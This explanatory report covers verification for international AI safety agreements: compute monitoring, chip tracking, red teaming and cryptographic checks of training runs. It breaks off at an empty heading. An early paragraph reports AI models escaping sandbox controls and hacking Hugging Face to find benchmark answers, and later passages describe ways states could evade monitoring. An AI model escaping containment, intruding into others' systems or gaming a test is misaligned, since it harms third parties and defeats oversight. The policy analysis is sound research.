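# Compute monitoring, joint red teaming and shared technical safeguards as measures of international AI safety cooperation

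## What are the three measures, and what problem do they answer?

Researchers have proposed compute monitoring, joint red teaming and shared technical safeguards as ways for states to cooperate when they fear the same dangers from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) but do not trust one another. The dangers include AI that helps terrorists build weapons of mass destruction, carries out cyberattacks, or escapes human control. These harms cross borders, so a state that regulates its own companies strictly is still exposed to AI built by companies in other states.

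In July 2026, during internal security tests, AI models at the American company OpenAI got round the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). The models were looking for answers to a benchmark test, Fortune (2026) reported, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. If they had broken into a foreign government's network instead, that government would have had to guess whether the intrusion was deliberate. Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, reported that security experts saw implications for international as well as American debates.

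### The measures and their vocabulary

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a query. Both use compute, the processing power of specialised AI chips. Engineers measure compute either in chips, converting different types to the equivalent number of a reference chip such as Nvidia's H100, or in single arithmetic steps called floating-point operations (FLOP). The size of a training run is measured by its total FLOP.

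Compute monitoring means tracking the chips that states hold and how they are used. For example, two governments might agree that no developer on their territory will train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and send inspectors to each other's data centres to check. Governments would monitor chips rather than models partly because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains, nobody can yet read a model's inner workings reliably enough to prove its properties to an outsider. Chips are also easier to track than data or algorithms, because they are physical, countable and hard to copy, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones.

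Red teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its failures before a real adversary does. It is one kind of evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In a joint exercise, testers from two governments attack the same model under one written protocol. They might, for example, try to get it to give the steps for making a pathogen. They then compare their findings.

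A technical safeguard is a device, program or standard that prevents or limits harm from AI. (In nuclear diplomacy, "safeguards" are the International Atomic Energy Agency's system for checking that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.) An example of a shared safeguard is a chip-security device that engineers from both sides design together, so that neither side has to fear a flaw hidden by the other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small processor, sealed in with the AI chip, that can produce checkable statements about what the chip has done and will do. If the two sides are unwilling to design it jointly, each could supply its own version of the processor, and the device would lock whenever the two gave different results. No such device is in service between rival states, and experts disagree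 widely on whether one could be. The UN board's brief records estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

### The assurance problem

Suppose one state makes its companies test every powerful model and hold back the dangerous ones, while its rival does not. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that the careful state may face the same hazards as before, from its rival's systems, and have a weaker AI industry too. Both governments can foresee this, so each may want restraint but refuse it without assurance that the other will also hold back. Baker and colleagues see signs of this in domestic politics: lobbyists in Washington have argued that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China, and Beijing has retreated from stricter proposals amid talk that failing to develop is the greatest threat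 to security.

Verification is the set of procedures that one party, the verifier, uses to gain confidence that another, the prover, is keeping to agreed rules.

A small game in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows why verification matters so much. Two states each choose whether to pause or advance the development of more capable AI. In each cell of the table, the first number is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

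| | State B pauses | State B advances |
|---|---|---|
| State A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| State A advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The numbers come from assuming that survival is worth 1 to each state and that strategic control is worth a further 4, which the two split evenly unless one advances alone and takes it all. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a state's total, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each state therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if both advance. If only one advances, it gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 and its rival gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

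Without monitoring, each state does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Advancing gives it a payoff of 3.2 rather than 2.5 if its rival pauses, and 1.0 rather than 0.6 if its rival advances. Both states therefore advance and get 1.0 each, though they would each get 2.5 if both paused.

Suppose each state has probability *p* of discovering a secret programme in time to respond. If it discovers one, it restarts its own development, because 1.0 is better than 0.6, and the cheat gets the payoff of a race instead of 3.2. The average payoff from cheating is then 3.2 − 2.2*p*. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, this is 2.98, and cheating is still the better choice. With a 50 percent chance, it is 2.1, and keeping the agreement is better. The break-even point is 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 percent.

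That threshold is low and deserves some suspicion, because Gan assumed the payoffs rather than measuring them. Deterring a government that valued control more highly would require a greater risk of discovery. A 32 percent chance of detection also makes cheating unprofitable only on average, and a government that cheats anyway gets away with it 68 percent of the time. States that found this intolerable could buy more monitoring, but only up to the 1.5 that each gains by cooperating. At Gan's illustrative price, the most monitoring that both would pay for has a slightly less than 50 percent chance of catching a secret programme in time. Detection also doesn't guarantee cooperation, because advancing remains each state's best response if it expects the other to advance.

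Monitoring has to detect a secret programme in time, and the time available shrinks as a pause continues. In Gan's example, the lagging state is six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to catch a leader that had paused. But chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret programme that starts two years into it needs only 5.74 months. Shorter warning requires more intensive monitoring, and with the leader's own window fixed at 12 months, the cost exceeds the benefit after month 18.9. An agreement that was stable at signing can therefore become unstable even if neither side breaks it.

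Others have argued that imperfect verification can be enough. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a state never needs certainty to join an agreement, and that trust can build on itself once each side has seen the other comply. Aarne and Petrie reach a similar view with a simple model of two blocs. If winning the race is worth about one and a half times the present balance of power, and cheating first gives at most a 75 percent chance of winning, then a perceived 10 percent risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement. Their conclusion would fail if a short burst of cheating could bring a decisive advantage before anyone responded. They thought this implausible in 2025 because they assumed verification would run in nearly real time, leaving a cheater perhaps hours to act. No one has yet built verification that fast, and with slower inspections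 the danger is considerably harder to dismiss.

### Separate action and joint action

Some kinds of cooperation raise the assurance problem more than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) divides cooperation into coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals separately and in parallel, and collaboration, in which they pursue shared goals jointly. The Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024 was coordination, because ministers from 27 nations and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses but undertook no joint work to do so. The American and British AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test AI models, collaborated when they ran a joint testing exercise.

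A cap on training compute involves both coordination and collaboration. Each state restrains its own developers, which is coordination, and the temptation in Gan's game fully applies. The inspections that make this restraint believable are collaboration. Joint red teaming is collaboration from the start. Neither side has to hold back, so a state loses little if its partner puts in less effort. States would have to collaborate to design a shared chip device, but each could then install it separately.

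Collaboration is risky because it brings rivals close to each other's technology. Bucknall and colleagues list four risks: joint work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or let a hostile partner plant a backdoor (a concealed way into a system). They judge that rivals would find it easier to work together on verification methods and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure or evaluations. Joint red teaming belongs to the harder group. The techniques that draw out a model's full ability in a test can also make the model more useful, and a test of its skill at cyberattack may require knowledge that states keep secret. Inspection carries a similar risk, since someone who visits a data centre to count chips also sees how its owner protects them. Gan's game leaves out this risk and counts only the resources that monitoring uses.

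The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, follow this pattern. Their academics write papers on AI safety together. Their governments had cooperated much less by early 2025, though they held a dedicated dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

### The four tasks of verification

To help a verifier judge whether a rival is complying, Baker and colleagues begin with declarations. The rival, called the prover, reports which large groups of AI chips it owns and what it has used them for, preferably through technology that keeps the models and data confidential. Computing that appears in these reports is called declared use, and the rest is undeclared use. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips running for months, roughly the scale of the most advanced AI development, so university laboratories and home computers fall outside the scheme.

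A prover can cheat on such a system in four ways, and the verifier has a task to match each.

| Task of the verifier | How a state could cheat | Measure that serves the task |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that declared work was as described | Report a harmless training run in place of the real one | Compute monitoring; shared chip device |
| Confirm that the declared model has the required properties | Report honestly and hope that nobody notices forbidden training data or a missing approval | Joint red teaming |
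| Account for all use of known data centres | Run an unreported job on chips that the verifier knows about | Compute monitoring; shared chip device |
| Show that no large hidden data centres exist | Train in a secret facility, or across many scattered chips | Compute monitoring |

If the verifier completes all four, compliance follows as a matter of logic: every large use of compute is on the books, and every use on the books obeys the rules. In practice each answer comes with some doubt, and the doubts matter unequally. A state that means to cheat will pick the task at which the verifier is weakest, so the whole system is about as good as its worst part. Suppose that inspectors would catch a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only once in five. The cheat builds the hidden data centre, and the real chance of discovery is 20 percent, well below even the modest threshold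 in Gan's game. (A state could also spread small violations across several tasks, which this rule of thumb ignores.)

The hardest part of verifying a cap on training compute is accounting for known data centres and ruling out hidden ones, because an oversized training run could take place in either. Inspectors must also confirm that the declared run was the size the developer reported. Checking that the model meets the cap is then easy, since it only requires comparing one number with the limit.

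Joint red teaming leaves much more unverified. Testers can learn whether the model they are given will help with a pathogen, but they cannot tell from its answers whether the developer deploys the same model or whether a stronger one is running elsewhere. As Baker and colleagues observe, a verifier could have perfect tests and still not know about hidden models that should be tested.

A chip-security device could supply part of what red teaming lacks by recording which jobs ran on which chips. Network taps, which record traffic between chips, and recomputation, which means rerunning declared work to see whether it gives the same result, could also supply part of it. Baker and colleagues caution, in a working paper without formal peer review, that many of these technologies do not yet exist or have never been tested against a determined attacker. Even a perfect device would provide no information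 about chips that do not carry it. Aarne and Petrie therefore pair their device with a registry of chip factories, chips and data centres, and expect national intelligence agencies to keep looking for anything the registry misses.

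## Can states find and count each other's AI chips?

To check whether a rival is obeying a limit on AI training, a state needs to know how many AI chips the rival has and where they are. It can learn some of this from a distance, without the rival's permission. A fuller count requires the rival's records, entry to its buildings or changes to the chips, and states do not yet give one another that access.

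### A worked example

Suppose a state secretly trains a model with 10^26 FLOP over 90 days. If each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it performs about 3.1 × 10^21 in that time, so the state needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts (kW) a chip, including cooling and other equipment, the site draws about 45 megawatts (MW), roughly the average demand of 37,000 American homes.

A site a tenth the size would need two and a half years for the same run, but in 90 days it could still complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives that as about the scale of the most powerful models of 2024. A draft international agreement of November 2025 set a far lower threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, as many chips as two ordinary AI servers hold.

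| Site | Chips | Power | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size | 32,000 | 45 MW | 90 days |
| One tenth | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 2.5 years |
| Threshold in the 2025 draft | 16 | 22 kW | About 500 years |

### Satellite images and electricity use

Commercial satellites can photograph details less than a metre across, enough to identify cooling units and deliveries of equipment. Infrared cameras can detect heat, and data centres turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared particularly promising because the heat from so many chips is difficult to mask. If a state built a 45 MW site without hiding it, the site would have a good chance of attracting attention. But images do not show which chips a building contains, and an ordinary cloud data centre looks much the same from above.

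A state that wanted to hide the site could put it underground and pump the heat into a large body of water. This would work rather well, because a river flowing at 100 cubic metres a second would warm by only about a tenth of a degree Celsius if it absorbed all 45 MW. The smaller site would warm it by a hundredth of a degree.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already compares satellite images with what states report about their nuclear activities, and a private group, the Open Nuclear Network, used commercial images to spot new tunnelling at China's Lop Nur test site. But a hall full of chips has fewer distinctive features than a nuclear test tunnel. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to their main verification methods.

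Electricity use gives a rough measure of how much computing a site does. A verifier could obtain grid data by espionage or, with the other state's consent, install meters. In the example, 45 MW for 90 days is about 97 million kilowatt-hours. At 1.4 kW per chip, that is 69 million chip-hours, and at 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, the total is 10^26 FLOP. This estimate depends heavily on how efficient the verifier assumes the chips are. If they did twice as much work for the same electricity, the same meter reading would mean 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

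Economists have similarly questioned China's growth figures by comparing them with its energy consumption. For AI, Wasil and colleagues caution that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations, and that a state could put its data centre inside a power station. The full-size site would use less than 5 percent of the output of a 1,000 MW station, and the smaller one less than 0.5 percent. The operator could pass off either site's electricity use as the station's own.

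### Sales and supply-chain records

A verifier can track the chips themselves instead of searching for data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this to be more reliable. Few companies can make advanced chips, whereas secret data centres may be hard to find, and scattered ones are increasingly able to train a model together. The verifier would start with an initial count of chips or with factory output, then record where each chip went.

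Parts of such a system exist. Customs records can reveal a surge of imports that a country's known data centres do not explain, and banks report suspicious payments. Under its Blue Lantern programme, the US State Department checks foreign buyers of American defence technology before and after delivery. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department acted at an earlier stage of the supply chain. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that chip factories and packaging companies worldwide now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the US government has not approved or authorised the designer.

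These rules serve American export control and do not create a register of the world's chips. A state could avoid them by making its own chips or hoarding older ones, and a buyer could use shell companies to hide its identity.

Even a good register could leave many chips unaccounted for. Suppose a state has received one million chips and inspectors can account for 97 percent of them. The other 30,000 may have burned out and been scrapped, or they may be running in one hidden site nearly as large as the full-size example. To tell the difference, inspectors would need evidence that the state had destroyed each scrapped chip.

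Smuggling in violation of American export controls shows how chips escape the records. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, and in an earlier case it accused three Chinese nationals of using Thailand and Malaysia as transit countries, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* says that Senator Mike Rounds's office cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. Assuming a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, eight such deals would buy at least 20,000 chips, well over half of what the full-size site needs.

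Some of these figures come from politicians campaigning for tighter controls, and the criminal charges are allegations. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had less reason to exaggerate. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he admitted to senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. Bloomberg had recently found Nvidia's Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre. According to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, the server maker Gigabyte then confirmed that it had originally shipped the machines to a Malaysian customer. The shipping record may have been accurate on the day of delivery, but it would not show where the servers went next.

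A count of the chips on a state's territory can also mislead because companies rent chips abroad. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes Chinese firms that use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without buying any. The November rule therefore also requires licences for chips going to data centres that supply a certain amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. Nvidia's own limit is looser. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that Nvidia told operators to get 51 percent of their business from non-Chinese companies, so nearly half could still come from Chinese ones. An international register would have to record who uses each chip as well as where it is.

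### Declarations and on-site counts

If the rival cooperates, it can declare its large data centres and the chips in each. A declaration alone would not reveal a secret site, because a cheating state would leave it out, but it gives the verifier a claim that other evidence can disprove. If a state has declared 12 sites, a satellite image of a thirteenth is evidence of a violation. So is a sales record for a chip whose serial number is not found at any declared site.

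Inspectors can then count the chips in person. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart did their work, suggests that inspectors could also check chips for tampering and set up cameras. MIRI believes that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, so it has strong reasons to want verification to succeed. Its claim that inspections could begin almost immediately is still plausible, because counting hardware requires no new technology.

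Inspectors do not need to count every chip to detect that some are missing. If a state had secretly removed a tenth of the chips from a declared hall, inspectors who looked for 50 randomly chosen serial numbers would find at least one missing 99.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^50). If it had removed only 1 percent, they would find at least one missing about 39 percent of the time with 50 checks and about 95 percent of the time with 300.

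The interval between inspections matters as much as the sample. If inspections were six months apart, a state could move chips to a hidden site, complete the 90-day run and return them before the next one. Cameras should prevent this if inspectors can trust the footage. But cameras would not show what the chips had computed, so inspectors would also need to check the computations themselves.

Nvidia already sends people to customers' sites after delivery to confirm that its products are still where they are allowed to be. Nuclear inspectors make comparable checks for governments. Rival governments do not yet inspect each other's AI chips, and inspectors could count chips only in buildings they knew about and could enter.

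### Location checks on the chips

A server at a known place can help to verify a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. The server sends an unpredictable message, and the chip signs it with a private key (a secret number stored inside the chip) and sends it back. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables bend and network equipment adds delay. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

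Timing a chip's reply to a server limits how far away the chip can be, because a cheat can delay the signal but cannot make it travel faster than light in the cable. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore and would fail a 10-millisecond test. The method is much weaker near a border. A chip within 1,000 km of a server in Hanoi could pass the same test, and that area includes a large part of southern China.

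Anyone who extracted a chip's private key could defeat a delay-based location check, because an ordinary computer in Singapore could use the key to pose as the chip while the chip worked in Shanghai. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from current chips. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia H100s. This is encouraging for catching commercial smugglers, but the chips' owner was willing, so the demonstration does not show that the keys are safe from a state's laboratories.

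Chips without the feature or without an outside connection would not respond. A missing response would be a reason to send an inspector, but it would not prove cheating, since chips also break down, sit in storage or run on isolated networks.

### The American bill and Nvidia's tool

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require chipmakers to track their advanced chips and notify the government if they suspected diversion. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, as FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), this version did not require companies to build location tracking or remote shut-off into their chips, and it accepted existing security practices as a way to comply.

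The Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December. Congress was still considering them then, and location verification was not law. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of one advocacy group, who saw as much as a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

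How much the law would add depends on the method regulators choose. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains that the draft allows facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips. An attestation is little more than a declaration, and only the signals would provide the delay measurement.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

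The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a separate objection, that compulsory location features would create new weaknesses in the chips and the systems that depend on them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that signal-based checks protect privacy and would let the United States approve more exports with less fear of smuggling. Even if the features are safe for ordinary customers, a rival government would have good reason to distrust features that American law requires in its chips.

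In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a software tool that runs a small program on the customer's server and sends Nvidia data about the chips, including their identity and condition. Sign-up was originally optional, as PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* describes, and Nvidia insisted that the chips themselves contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (specialised companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies can then verify their chips' identity and location during audits by American officials.

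The tool covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, about three times the number in the full-size example. Its cryptographic check of a chip's identity works on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, which includes the H100, according to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool also uses signal delay to estimate location, though this rests on one brief news item. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for operators who don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

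Honest operators may willingly adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive in the server business whose company will use the tool if it helps customers get approval for chips. But a smuggler could buy through another kind of company and never install it.

The bill and the tool would both help the US government keep track of American chips abroad. But they would not give China any information about American data centres, and they do not cover chips that China designs and makes for itself. An agreement between the two countries would need to let each check the other.

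### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People who build or run a secret site may know things that cameras and customs forms don't reveal, including what the chips are for. Baker and colleagues propose reaching them through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. None of these methods requires new technology, and all three could help with every verification task, from detecting false declarations to finding hidden data centres.

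Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of these methods is unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those accomplices are.

If 200 people know about a secret site and each independently has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63 percent. If only 30 people know, it falls to about 14 percent. If all 200 know but the state selects and frightens them so that each has only a 0.05 percent chance of reporting the site, it falls to about 10 percent. No one knows the real number of people involved in a secret AI project or how likely each is to report it, and a state that intends to cheat will try to lower both.

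Wasil and colleagues suggest encouraging reports with rewards, anonymous channels, legal support and cross-border protection. They model this on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in 2016 to settle a case over its misuse of customers' money, and the three people who exposed it later shared $83 million in awards.

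The US Senate has passed a bill to do something similar for chip smuggling. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, announced the unanimous vote in May 2026, which sent the bill to the House. The bill would also pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines. Officials would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and employers could not dismiss or harass the whistleblower.

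Those protections do much less for an employee whose government is breaking a treaty than for one whose company is breaking the law, because the government controls the police and the courts and may also control the telephone lines. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that such a government could physically or digitally stop employees from contacting a verifier, so they propose that inspectors regularly interview staff in person. If inspectors speak privately to everyone, being interviewed does not identify anyone as an informer. An employee who did report a violation would probably still need a safe way out of the country, perhaps with their family.

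Interviewers might notice inconsistencies between accounts, but well-prepared staff can lie convincingly. Better lie detection could help, although Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse it. They also note that intelligence agencies can work without the rival's consent, but that others struggle to verify their findings. An intercepted message may convince the government that holds it, but that government may refuse to publish it for fear of exposing the source.

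### Would a large hidden site escape notice?

No one has tested these methods together against a state that was hiding AI chips, so the entries in this table are judgements.

| Method | 32,000 chips | 3,200 chips | 16 chips | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Likely to notice an open site, unlikely to notice a buried one | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| Electricity use | Likely on a public grid, doubtful inside a power station | Doubtful | No | Partly, through grid data |
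| Sales and supply-chain records | Likely if the chips came from abroad | Possible | Unlikely | Partly, for export control |
| Declarations | Only by contradiction with other evidence | Same | Same | No |
| On-site counts | Only missing chips at known sites | Same | Possible, with a large sample | The technique does, an agreement does not |
| Location checks | Yes, if the chips carry them and the keys are safe | Same | Same | In demonstrations and some commercial use |
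| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Fair chance | Lower, with fewer insiders | Very low | Yes, except for agreed interviews |

One reason to expect that a large site would be found is that it leaves several kinds of trace at once. Wasil and colleagues compare the detection methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. If satellite images, electricity data, supply-chain records and human sources each had an independent 20 percent chance of exposing the site, there would be a 59 percent chance that at least one succeeded. That is well above the 32 percent chance of detection at which cheating stopped being worthwhile in Gan's game.

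However, these chances are probably not independent. A state could defeat both the satellites and the electricity estimates by burying the site at a power station, which would lower the combined chance of detection to 36 percent. If it also used chips from its own factories, only human sources would remain, with a 20 percent chance of detection.

The smuggling cases give some support to each side. Reporters and prosecutors found chips that the people involved had tried to conceal. But nobody knows how many shipments they missed, and the Shanghai servers were in a data centre, not in an underground site that a government was keeping secret.

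Splitting the run among ten sites of 4.5 MW would make each one much harder to find, if the state could get them to train a single model. It would also give the verifier ten sites to look for, and if each had a 5 percent chance of discovery, the verifier would find at least one about 40 percent of the time. One small site would be weak evidence of a forbidden run, though, and the state could say it was an ordinary data centre that someone had forgotten to declare.

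Satellites and electricity data are useless for finding a group of 16 chips, so a verifier would have to rely almost entirely on tracking each chip from the factory. Many universities and small companies own that many, so a state that accepted the 2025 draft would open much of its ordinary computing to inspection, as well as its leading AI laboratories.

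## Can a computation be checked without revealing the model?

By counting the chips at a site, a verifier can estimate how much the site can compute, but not what it has computed. The owner of 32,000 chips could spend 90 days using them to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. The owner could show which it did by handing over its data, code and weights, but its rival would then have the model. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check the owner's records without giving them to the rival.

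### Snapshots of the weights

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed the scheme that much of the later work builds on. While a chip trains a model, its memory holds part of the model's current weights. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would pause the work, copy those weights into the owner's storage and record a fingerprint of them. The timing would be random because an owner who could predict it could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

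Cryptographers call this kind of fingerprint a hash, a short number calculated from the data. Changing one digit of the data changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from the hash or to find different data with the same hash. An owner who gives a verifier the hash has therefore committed to the data without revealing it.

The owner would also keep a transcript of each training run, containing the data in the order used, the settings, and copies of the whole model saved along the way (checkpoints). Inspectors would choose chips at random, read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. For each fingerprint, the owner would have to produce a transcript that explains it. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, retrain from the earlier one and check whether the result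 is close to the later one. They would do this on computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection, so they would learn whether the transcript passed the check without seeing the data.

Inspecting a small number of chips can be enough to detect a forbidden run. Suppose a state has a million chips and uses 32,000 of them for such a run. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 percent of those chips will have taken at least one within 30 days. A chip chosen at random from the million then has about a 3 percent chance of holding evidence, and inspectors who examine 75 chips have a 90 percent chance of finding some. Snapshots taken before the run passes the legal limit are not evidence of a violation, so Shavit's guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit. He estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere among ten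 million chips worldwide. For comparison, the IAEA had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

Shavit acknowledged gaps in the scheme. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features. An owner with unlimited physical access can probably defeat a chip's built-in software, so the scheme relies on inspectors noticing the damage. Forged transcripts are a harder problem. Other researchers had already fooled the checking method that Shavit adapted, and a state might be willing to spend more on a forgery than it had spent on the training run.

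One remedy is to make the owner commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it cannot know which weights the snapshots will record. It is not obvious how to do this for some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own data during training.

### Fingerprints of the traffic

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, proposes collecting the evidence from the cables instead of the chips, so that the system could monitor chips data centres already own. The proposal assumes that a group of servers can communicate with the outside world only through monitored cables.

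1. A customer's question enters the servers through a monitored cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap on the cable fingerprints everything that passes, without interpreting it.
2. The fingerprints leave on an optical fibre that splits the light, so both sides receive the same signal. The prover recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap is sending out nothing else.
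3. The prover stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch of it was.
4. The verifier later picks fingerprints at random and sends its choice into a sealed facility inside the prover's data centre.
5. The prover brings in the matching data, together with the model and a record of the hardware and software it used.
6. Computers belonging to each side check the data against the fingerprints, run the computation again and compare the result with the original. They also check the job against the rules, for instance by confirming that the model is on an approved list.
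7. If the two sides' computers agree, a short verdict leaves the facility. If they disagree, nothing leaves.

The prover commits to all its records before it learns which ones the verifier will check, so it cannot prepare good records for the sample alone. If the check passes, the verifier learns only that the sampled records were true and obeyed the rules.

The choice of cable affects how much the taps can reveal. Baker and colleagues consider taps on the connections of individual chips very difficult to install, while taps further out capture less. Cankaya chose the cables that link servers to the outside, because those between chips carry far more data and any delay on them slows the work. A tap there would make it hard for the state to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but it would not directly detect the training itself.

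Baker and colleagues also suggest that a verifier could test whether most of a cluster's memory holds particular data, such as random numbers or the weights of a declared model. If it does, little memory is left for a secret job.

### The sealed facility

The computers in the sealed facility handle the prover's secrets in readable form, and neither side would have reason to trust a computer supplied by the other. Inspecting the chips would not solve this, because researchers have hidden flaws in a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuitry, and such flaws are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

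In his design, each side therefore needs to trust only its own computers. The parts that both sides must inspect cannot compute. A fibre splitter can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

A malicious device could still hide information in the timing or modulation of its light pulses. To prevent this, the prover receives each outgoing signal and sends it on with fresh pulses at times it chooses. The verifier's device gets a copy back, so it can confirm that the prover has not altered the message.

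These checks depend on physical security. Both sides would have to watch who enters the building and what they touch, and use sensors to detect radio or sound signals that could bypass the taps. Scher and Thiergart rate joint monitoring of a data centre's entrances as highly feasible within two years, because existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them.

Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic showed how several parties could inspect the code used for a check. Checking with code has an advantage over using human inspectors, who remember whatever they happen to see. But these organisations were cooperating, so the demonstration does not show that the method would withstand a government trying to break it.

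Cankaya's system as a whole is a design, and his draft paper invites experts to find its mistakes. He wants the system to cost less than 10 percent of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 percent, but nobody has built it and measured its cost.

### How many samples are enough?

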